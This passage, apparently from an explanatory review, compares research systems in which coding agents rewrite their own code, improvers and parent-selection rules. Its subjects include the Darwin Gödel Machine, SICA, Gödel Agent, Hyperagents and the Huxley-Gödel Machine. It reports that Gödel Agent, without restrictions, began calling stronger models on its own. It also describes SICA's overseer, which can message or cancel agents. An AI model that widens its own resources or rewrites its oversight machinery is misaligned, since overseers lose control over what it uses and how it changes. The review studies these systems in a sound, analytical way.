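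On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because luck affects it less. The researchers also report that the best agent scored far above Aider when both had a single attempt. Aider is a popular coding agent that people had developed and tested against Polyglot for over a year.

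These scores come from an earlier generation of models. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, creates tools while it works, which raised its score from 70.6% to 75.4%. It started about 20 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, so most of the difference between the two systems must have come from something other than the new tools, probably largely from a newer model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain in the 2025 experiment is more informative than its final score, because the model stayed the same.

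### What the search added

Zhang and colleagues publish the code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent. There are six:

- The agent tries again if its patch is empty or changes only test files.
- It can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
- It edits by string replacement. This change produced agent 24.
- When a conversation exceeds the model's length limit, a model call summarises everything except the last two messages, and the agent continues from the summary.
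- It writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose the best.
- Each new attempt includes a record of earlier patches with their test scores and reports. The model now chooses only between patches that tie for the best test score.

Agent 24 already scored 40.5%. If the list is in chronological order, the first three changes account for about two-thirds of the total gain. Zhang and colleagues describe agent 24 as a key innovation, and many later agents descend from it.

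To have a model choose between patches, the search used existing functions that apparently came with the starting repository. The agent already imports `score_tie_breaker`, which makes the choice, before the first of the six changes, and none of the changes adds the functions that run the project's tests. The starting agent's main function did not use these helpers. The search did have to write the string-replacement command and the summariser.

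The Polyglot run produced similar changes. Its best agent makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each, and gives the next attempt a summary of the results. The agent's editor gained line ranges, string replacement, insertion and an undo command. A later change expanded the summary with error messages, pass rates and recommendations for the next attempt, and added separate code to read Python, JavaScript and Rust test output.

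One of the Polyglot changes seems to have made the insertion command slightly worse. New text now goes after the chosen line instead of before it, but the command still rejects line numbers below 1, so it can no longer insert text above the first line of a file. The agent can still add text there with string replacement.

### Two dips on the way

In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. The search kept both anyway, and their line eventually led to an agent that outperformed all its predecessors. A method that always extended the best agent so far would have abandoned this line after the first drop in score.

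In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, where three of the five researchers worked, describes some weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs. The lineage fits that description but does not prove it. These scores are noisy, so an agent that seemed worse than its parent may have been just as good. A search without lower-scoring ancestors might also have reached the same features, since line-range viewing and string replacement are useful regardless of an agent's ancestry.

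Stepping stones also include more than agents whose scores temporarily fall. Judging by the two editors, an agent can score higher than its parent and still be a poor base for further changes. With both in the archive, the search could try each approach instead of being limited to whichever came first.

### SICA builds on its best version

Robeyns and colleagues published their self-improving coding agent, SICA, a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA solves coding tasks, edits its own repository and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The main difference is that SICA always uses its best version so far as the parent, which writes the next version by editing its own code. If the three agents in the table above had equal costs and running times, SICA would choose the one with a score of 0.5 every time.

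Robeyns and colleagues define "best" by a utility that combines success, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per problem. A gain of ten percentage points in the score is worth as much as saving $2 or one minute on each problem. SICA allows five minutes per problem and halves the utility if the agent runs out of time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule does not include cost or speed.

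SICA also chooses its own improvements. Its best version reads the archive, including the failures, then picks an idea and implements it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model, o1, proposes the idea.

SICA's starting agent was more elaborate. The main agent could delegate work to other agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning, each with its own conversation. A separate model call, the overseer, checked the whole system every 30 seconds by default. If an agent had got stuck or strayed from its task, the overseer could send it a message or cancel it. SICA could modify all these parts.

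In the main experiment, SICA ran for 15 iterations at a cost of about $7,000, mostly with the same Claude model as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Robeyns and colleagues tested it on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks of their own for editing files and finding definitions in code. The results for the starting version, the version with the best SWE-bench score and the last version were:

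| | Start | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Finding definitions | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| Average cost per problem | $1.91 | $2.20 | $1.70 |
| Average time per problem | 130 s | 117 s | 115 s |

The SWE-bench score fluctuated from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Version 13 also cost more and took longer to run than version 12, so under SICA's rule no later version would be built from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept a version like this as a possible parent.

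The rise from 17% to 53% is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%. The tasks differed, and Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score. Much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing, which matters less when an agent has more time.

SICA's starting agent could change a file only by overwriting it, and the system soon wrote tools that edit by line range or by listing the differences. All three self-editing runs replaced whole-file overwriting with more precise editing tools. Overwriting was clearly a weakness worth fixing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most or all of the code in all three runs, so the similar solutions may also reflect what the model had learned from existing editors.

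At iteration 9, SICA added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a name is defined. Its score for finding definitions rose from 33% to 40%, and its SWE-bench score from 27% to 47%, although a jump that large on 50 tasks probably includes some luck. Robeyns and colleagues note that the tool may have benefited from the benchmarks being mostly Python.

SICA achieved much less on problems that depend mainly on reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with o3-mini as the reasoning agent. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, while the complete system averaged 76% across the two. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra components meant to encourage reasoning can interrupt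 a model that already reasons well.

They also found that early ideas had a lasting influence. If SICA began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, later versions tended to produce variations on it. The archive included the failed versions as a warning, but this did not reliably lead the system to new ideas. Sampling parents more widely could help, since another lineage may start from a different idea. Zhang and colleagues got lower scores when they tried SICA's selection rule in their own system, but that system also differed from SICA in its diagnosis step, benchmark tasks and starting agent.

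### What the machine cannot edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine can change its agents' prompts, tools and workflow, but several parts of the system stay fixed. The most important one for the claim of self-improvement is the diagnosis step, in which o1 reads an agent's code and its latest failures and proposes a feature. The model and its prompt are the same at iteration 80 as at iteration 1. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes this way of generating instructions for self-modification as "fixed and handcrafted". A better coding agent may carry out a proposal more reliably, but it influences what o1 proposes only indirectly, through the code and failures that o1 reads.

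Zhang and colleagues say that their system removes the need for a fixed, handcrafted meta agent. The agent does write the code without one, but people still chose the model and wrote the prompt used to decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent could in principle analyse its own logs and propose its own changes, as SICA already does.

The agents also cannot edit the outer loop. People chose the benchmark, the stages of testing, the requirement for entering the archive and the formula for selecting parents. An agent might discover a better way to divide effort between promising designs, but the loop would still use the values 10 and 0.5 in its selection formula.

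Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection rule fixed because they had limited computing power. The loop is ordinary code, so a coding agent could rewrite it, but testing the result would take a lot of computing. Researchers can judge a new editor by running one agent on some benchmark tasks. To judge a new selection rule, they would have to run a search long enough to see whether the rule led to better agents, then do the same for every other rule they wanted to compare. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evolving this part of the algorithm could take exponentially more computing to reach the same improvements.

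## Can the improving procedure itself be improved?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt stays fixed, so the search is unlikely to find a kind of change that the prompt never leads the model to propose. People could add another agent to improve the prompt, but they would have to write that agent's instructions, which would also stay fixed, so the same limit would apply one level up. *Hyperagents* calls this an infinite regress and tries to escape it with a program that can rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting.

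Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express the difference in two formulas, which in simplified form are:

π′ = I(π, r)

π′, I′ = I(π, I, r, g)

Here π is the agent's way of solving tasks, r is its score, and I is the procedure that improves π. In the first formula, I produces a new version of π but stays the same. In the second, I also produces its own replacement, I′, guided by a goal g.

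Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that most self-improving agents fit the first formula. They think an agent should be able to assess its own abilities, decide what to learn next, and judge whether its way of learning is working, but that in current systems people mostly build these functions into a fixed loop. A fixed loop does more harm outside coding, where getting better at a task doesn't necessarily make an agent better at modifying itself.

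### STOP: an improver applied to itself

An early attempt to make the improver editable came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They began with a short program, the seed improver, which takes another program and a function for scoring it. The seed improver asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

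Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The current improver Iₜ₋₁ uses the language model L to write its successor Iₜ. The function û scores each candidate improver by running it on a set of ordinary programs and averaging the scores of the resulting programs. If a candidate turns three programs into versions that score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its own score is 0.7.

The main test problem was learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labelled according to whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one improved improver on five other problems without further optimisation. It beat the seed improver on all five, scoring 75% against 21% on random logic formulas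 but only 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem.

With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the scores fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed an improver that replaced text at random. This did little damage to a short task program, but more damage when the improver was applied to its own, longer code. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so after a bad round it must continue from the damaged version.

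### Gödel Agent: editing a running program

Yin and colleagues made the whole agent editable while it runs. Gödel Agent reads its functions from the computer's memory and replaces them there, a technique called monkey patching. It starts with a simple way of solving tasks, such as chain-of-thought, and an improvement routine that the model can also rewrite. The routine lets the model choose among four actions: read the agent's code, test the agent on the tasks, rewrite the code, or start another round of improvement.

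With GPT-3.5 answering the test questions, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on the mathematics benchmark MGSM, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. Its leads on DROP, MMLU and GPQA were at most 1.5 points. The Meta Agent Search results in this comparison came from searches that started with seed designs. When Hu and colleagues started from an empty archive instead, Meta Agent Search had scored 67.5% on MGSM, which is higher than Gödel Agent's score.

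Without restrictions, Gödel Agent scored 90.6% on MGSM, but mainly because it had begun calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, it made six failed attempts at improvement, then replaced the language model with an ordinary search algorithm it wrote, which solved every puzzle.

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often self-modification goes wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them, and 14 ended below the starting level. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically after the agent had broken its own improvement routine. Gödel Agent has no archive of other agents to fall back on.

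The agent edited its improvement routine in ways that seemed useful, such as adding more detailed error analysis. But the main ablation only removed tools the agent started with, such as error handling. It did not include a version whose improvement routine was fixed, so it can't show how much of the gain came from changes to that routine.

### Hyperagents: two agents in one program

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves tasks, with a meta agent, which modifies agents. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. A team that included two of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM)'s developers released the method in March 2026. They call their system DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H, because it keeps the DGM's archive and outer loop.

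In DGM-H, one step of self-modification is c = p.modify(p, A) in the earlier notation, where A is the archive with its evaluation results. The parent's own meta agent reads the results and decides what to change, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine passed the parent an instruction from o1.

The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the response. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations remaining. The editor already offers string replacement, which the Darwin Gödel Machine lacked at first and had to add.

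| The hyperagent can edit | Stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the number of model calls | The foundation model |
| Tools, memory and logging | The tasks and the evaluation function |
| Control flow and error handling | The number of iterations and the time limit for each |
| The way it analyses results and plans changes | The rule for selecting parents (except in one trial) |

The outer loop scores only the task agent's work, so a better meta agent does not raise a child's expected score if the task agent is unchanged. The improvement shows up only if the child's descendants score higher.

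### Results over five runs

The team ran each method five times and reported the median score with a 95% interval, calculated by resampling the five results. With so few runs, this interval stretches from the worst run to the best. All scores normally fall between 0 and 1.

On the coding benchmark Polyglot, 80 iterations of DGM-H raised its score on the full set of tasks from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280). The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 0.142 to 0.307 with the same models. The gains are similar, although DGM-H had no diagnosis prompt written for coding. However, making the diagnosis step editable brought no clear advantage in coding, the field for which people had designed that step.

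The other main experiment covered two tasks in the same runs of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, code that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing so that a reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, the agent had to write a new function to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

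| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
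| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and some of the early progress came from fixing that. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so about half the papers had actually been accepted. An agent that always gave the same correctly formatted answer would score around 0.5. The hand-written reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a more informative baseline. The median run beat it, but the worst run did not. The team also notes that it did not control for models remembering the published decisions.

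The robot result is smaller but clearer. The hand-written reward function is based directly on height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. A higher score requires jumping, so the reward has to encourage the robot to crouch first. All five DGM-H runs beat the standing score, though the worst only slightly.

DGM-H did significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks. This was expected, because the older system's fixed prompt was written for improving coding. When the researchers rewrote that prompt by hand for the new tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine came much closer, and DGM-H's remaining lead was not statistically significant. The test compares runs in pairs. With five pairs, its exact form can reach significance only if the same method does better in every pair, so a modest real advantage could easily go undetected.

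The version with a fixed meta agent also did significantly worse, which the team takes as evidence that editing the meta agent matters. But this version kept the starting meta agent, with its one-line instruction, for the whole run, so the experiment shows only that an editable improver beats a very basic fixed one. DGM-H has not been shown to outperform the hand-customised machine, which has a fixed improver that people designed with care.

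### What the meta agents added

The meta agents wrote code to record scores across iterations and store their conclusions. In one run, the meta agent noted that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, since it accepted only 25% of papers. By generation 66, the agent was accepting 94%, and its accuracy had fallen from 63% to 52%. In its notes, the meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous generation and planned to add explicit rejection criteria. Other meta agents added a check for one-sided predictions or adapted their strategy to the number of iterations left, making bold changes early and small repairs near the end.

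Nobody had asked for these features. They resemble the abilities that Liu and van der Schaar call for, such as judging whether an earlier change worked. The team did not remove the memory and the score tracker one at a time, so the examples don't show how much each feature helped.

### Measuring an improver with imp@k

A rising task score cannot show whether the meta agent has become better, because a fixed meta agent can also produce better task agents over time. *Hyperagents* therefore introduces a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. The researchers freeze a meta agent, give it a starting task agent, and let it write up to k new task agents, building on its own earlier attempts. They pick the one with the best validation score and calculate:

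imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

Suppose the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test tasks, and the meta agent writes three new agents with validation scores of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.30. The researchers choose the agent that scored 0.35. If it scores 0.32 on the test tasks, imp@3 is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12.

They used this measure to test whether an improver developed on some tasks would help with another. The new task was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robots, they chose one hyperagent whose descendants had quickly improved on it. Gains counted for less in later generations, so an improvement of 0.10 counted as 0.06 in a child and 0.036 in a grandchild. They made this choice without using any results from the grading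 task.

After 50 iterations, the starting meta agent and the agents transferred from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median imp@50 of 0.0. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 (0.540–0.630), significantly higher than the starting meta agent.

A transferred hyperagent brings along both its task agent and its meta agent, and either could explain the gain. To separate them, the team went through the code changes in each lineage and undid those that affected one part or the other:

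| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs, lowest first | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the strongest evidence that DGM-H gets better at improving. The "neither" and "meta agent only" rows have the same task agent, model and number of iterations, so the difference comes from the search's changes to the meta agent. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the result was consistent across five separately evolved meta agents.

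The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the 0.62 comes from noticing and fixing that problem. The starting meta agent mostly failed to do even this in 50 iterations. Much of the transferred meta agents' advantage may come from a basic habit, such as reading the evaluation results before changing the code. That would still be a general improvement, but from a very low starting point.

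### Do the gains compound?

If improvements to the improver build on one another, a search that starts with a transferred hyperagent should stay ahead of one that starts from scratch. The team ran both for 200 iterations on the grading task, this time letting the meta agents keep changing. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and those from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which was not a statistically significant difference. The transferred agents had also been through an earlier 100-iteration search on other tasks. Their head start was clear after 50 iterations with frozen meta agents, but this experiment does not show that it leads to a better final result.

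The researchers also combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader for this benchmark. After 200 iterations, the best version scored 0.700 on the 100 test tasks, compared with 0.670 for the original. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader recognised more of the partial and almost correct solutions but fewer of the correct ones. So the method can also improve a competent agent, though by much less than one that starts at zero.

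For progress to be self-accelerating, each improved meta agent would have to produce a still better one, with gains that grow for the same amount of computing. imp@50 compares a starting meta agent with a later one, and two points can't show whether the rate of improvement is rising. *Hyperagents* says that its results do not establish self-acceleration, since the experiments used fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation procedures. In these settings, progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The experiments also measured progress per iteration, but an evolved agent may use more model calls in each one, so its progress per dollar may not be faster.

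A later system offers a closer look at a single self-edit. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a similar pair of agents to design optimisers, programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One agent edits the optimiser's code, while a "hyper agent" edits the other agent's prompt and its own instructions. The best optimiser averaged 0.967 on held-out test functions, compared with 0.894 for the strongest existing method they tested. (The paper's headline gain of 121.7% takes the weakest method's score as its zero point.)

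At step 63 of that search, the hyper agent first edited its own instructions to require a systematic review of earlier code changes. It then rewrote the other agent's prompt to suggest two new directions, and the score rose from 0.918 to 0.971. We would expect to see this sequence if the hyper agent were getting better at making improvements. But the new prompt might have worked as well without the self-edit, and we can't tell from one case which change mattered.

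### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary trial, the DGM-H team also opened up part of the outer loop. The search began by picking parents at random, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the selection rule. In all five runs, the agents soon arrived at versions of a well-known formula called UCB, or upper confidence bound:

priority = score + w · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

n is the number of children an agent already has, N is the total number of children, and w sets the weight of exploration. The second term is larger for agents with few children, so the search does not keep returning to the same leading agents. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some of them also increased exploration when progress stalled.

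Averaged over paper review and robot reward design, the test score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The team suspects that the evolved rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. An agent also gets little feedback on such a rule, since it sees only how the current run is going, not how it would have gone with different parents.

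## Which agents in the archive should have descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents assumes that agents that solve more coding tasks also produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026) and found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports runs of three searches: the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and its own method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). After each run, the highest score reached by each agent's descendants was correlated with the evidence that the method uses to choose parents. That evidence is the agent's own score in the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, and the pooled test results of its descendants in HGM. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

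| Evidence used to predict the best descendant | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Descendants' results (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests. An agent's own score had a correlation of at most 0.444 with its best descendant's score, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that score.

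Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the whole branch that contained the best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself. HGM's figures therefore measure how well the descendants in an agent's other branches predict its best one, and they can cover only agents with at least two children. Each method also seems to have had its own archive in this analysis, so the rows differ in more than the type of evidence.

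Noise also explains part of the gap. A score from 60 tasks is imprecise, which obscures any relationship between parents and descendants, while a group of descendants may have many more test results in total. The low correlations therefore don't prove that solving tasks and producing good successors are separate abilities. But a search can use only the noisy score, so the score is a weak guide whether or not the abilities are separate.

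### Judging an agent by its descendants

Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Mammals are one example. Wang, Piękos and colleagues define an agent's clade-level metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over all a′ in C(T_B, a)

Here T is the current archive, T_B is the archive when the budget runs out, C(T_B, a) is the clade of agent a in that final archive, and U(a′) is the true success rate of agent a′. This version assumes that the search can recognise its best agent at the end.

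The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper proves that a program with access to the true clade-metaproductivity (CMP) could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses none of the search budget and that every self-modification uses the same amount. In this setting the machine only chooses between a parent and its newest child, and CMP is the expected final result of each choice. Nobody can look up the true CMP, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. The theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP, but its guarantee does not cover a search that relies on estimates.

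HGM's estimate is the share of tests passed across the whole clade so far:

ĈMP(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

S(a) and F(a) are the total numbers of passed and failed tests for a and all its descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents have two working children each:

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 37 of 70 | 0.53 |
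| Agent B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 19 of 50 | 0.38 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make B about 1.4 times as likely as A to become a parent. HGM favours A because changes to A have tended to work out well and changes to B have not.

HGM chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling rather than always taking the agent with the highest estimate. It draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), which centres close to the estimate and narrows as test results accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At the start of a search, τ is 1 and A's draw would be higher than B's about 95% of the time. Once half the budget is spent, τ is 2 and the same test results would put A ahead about 99% of the time. HGM also draws numbers for A's children, so one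 of them may become the next parent instead.

A new agent has no descendants, so HGM's estimate for it depends entirely on the agent's own tests. Clade results can help HGM decide whether to return to an older agent, but they cannot show which of two new agents will have better descendants.

The estimate is also an average, whereas CMP concerns the best member of the clade. One excellent descendant among many poor ones could have little effect on the estimate. HGM reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the average.

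### Making new agents or testing old ones

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child on a batch of tasks as soon as it creates it. HGM instead decides at every step whether to create a new agent or run one existing agent on one more task. It creates an agent whenever

N^α ≥ |T|

where N is the number of tests run so far and |T| is the number of agents in the archive. Wang, Piękos and colleagues set α to 0.6. After 100 tests the rule allows about 16 agents, and after 800 it allows about 55. The average number of tests per agent therefore rises from about 6 to about 15. If every agent took 60 tests, as a promising child does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

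HGM also uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test, but with only each agent's own results. An agent that fails its first nine tasks is therefore unlikely to get many more tests, while one that keeps succeeding soon has a reliable score.

Separating the two kinds of step also lets HGM run many of them in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish. This biases an agent's early scores upward, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had taken more than 50 tests.

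In the main experiment, all three methods started from the same agent, and each could run up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 rewrote the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks, two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine (53.3%) and four more than SICA (50.0%). On Polyglot, with two Qwen3-Coder models, the scores in the same order were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, which fit 18, 16 and 15 of 59 tasks. Differences this small could easily be luck, and there is only one result per method on each benchmark. SICA's SWE-bench run also hit repeated errors after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the model.

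The difference in computing time was much larger. HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench Verified and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Some of the saving must come from running in parallel rather than from choosing better parents. HGM changed both at once, and also how it allocates tests, so the experiment does not show how much the clade estimate contributed.

In a longer run, HGM used 8,000 tests spread over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The run had no comparison search with the same budget, and the final score comes from the same tasks that guided the search.

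Wang, Piękos and colleagues also found an agent that had changed how it modifies itself. When told to make one change to its code, it made several in succession and refined the result. This behavior might help later generations without raising the agent's own score, a possibility CMP is meant to capture. They did not measure whether it helped.

### Parents that share experience

HGM may find a better branch to extend, but it keeps the branches separate. If an agent in one branch develops a good search tool and an agent in another develops a good way to run tests, neither can use what the other developed. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with *Group-Evolving Agents* (GEA), which chooses parents in groups and lets each parent learn from the whole group.

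GEA chooses a group by performance and novelty. It describes each agent by a list of ones and zeros showing which of a set of tasks it solved. The distance between two agents is

d = 1 − (tasks both solved) / √(tasks the first solved × tasks the second solved)

If one agent solved 16 tasks and another solved 25, with 10 in common, the distance between them is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. GEA can therefore compare scaffolds without comparing their code, but it treats two very different programs as identical if they solve the same tasks.

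The agents with the highest values of score × √novelty become parents. An agent with a score of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.15, which puts it ahead of an agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.12. In the experiments, each group had two parents and produced two children:

1. Each parent contributes the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result.
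2. The program pools this material and gives all of it to both parents.
3. For each parent, OpenAI's o1 model studies the pool and suggests changes to the prompts, tools or workflow.
4. Each parent implements its own suggestions in its own code. The children join the archive if they run and can still do basic coding.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which each parent saw only its own records. They identified nine tools that had driven improvement on SWE-bench Verified. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The comparison search's best agent had only five. Other branches of that search had found the remaining four, but without sharing, the best agent's lineage could get them only by reinventing them.

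The researchers also counted the earlier agents that contributed to each search's best agent, and found 17 for GEA and 9 for the comparison search. This count is less informative because it naturally rises when each child can draw on two parents. The evidence about the tools is more direct, although the researchers chose the nine tools after the runs.

Another test measured how quickly an agent could be repaired after bugs were put into its code. GEA paired the broken agent with a working one from the same original group and repaired it in 1.4 iterations on average, while the isolated agent needed 5. Five trials are enough to show a consistent difference here, but the result is unsurprising because only GEA's agent could consult a closely related working agent.

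Both searches produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and ran the agents in the first part of each search, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in the last part. GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be partly due to the change of model. The comparison search changed models on the same schedule and reached 56.7%.

Even so, the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. The two scores seem to come from different samples, since GEA's 71.0% fits 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while 56.7% fits 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500. On Polyglot, the final scores of 88.3% and 68.3% both fit samples of 60 tasks, and that 12-task difference is harder to attribute to chance. GEA also chose its parents by a different rule, so some of its lead may come from selection rather than sharing.

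### Comparing agents to decide what to change

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier methods keep a record of every agent's work on every task it has tried but use only one failed attempt to decide each change. Their method, MGM, keeps HGM's rules for creating and testing agents. When it creates one, it chooses at random among up to three ways of gathering evidence:

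- Clonal mutation uses one agent's failure on one task, as HGM does.
- Reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's work on two tasks, at least one of which it failed. The agent looks for a weakness behind both results.
- Cross-lineage hybridisation compares the work of two agents from different lineages on the same task. The agent that gets modified looks for something useful in the other's approach.

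In hybridisation, a name taken from biology, one agent changes its own code after reading another agent's log, without splicing the two programs together. For example, if one agent ran the existing tests before editing and solved the task, the other adds a similar step to its own code.

The comparison can also change which agent has a child. MGM uses HGM's rule to pick a candidate parent, but if that agent solved the shared task and the other agent failed it, MGM modifies the one that failed. If both failed, MGM gives priority to the lineage with the higher success rate.

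To create more opportunities for comparison, MGM keeps a pool of tasks that at least one agent has failed, and later agents are more likely to get tasks from this pool. The extra comparisons reuse records from ordinary tests, so they require no additional testing.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simplified model in which every task depends on several parts of an agent. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires searching files, editing code and running tests. Any of the three parts could be faulty. If the agent also fails a task that requires editing code and installing a package, and one defect caused both failures, the defect must be in the editing. The chance that a change will fix a fault is

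p = s · q

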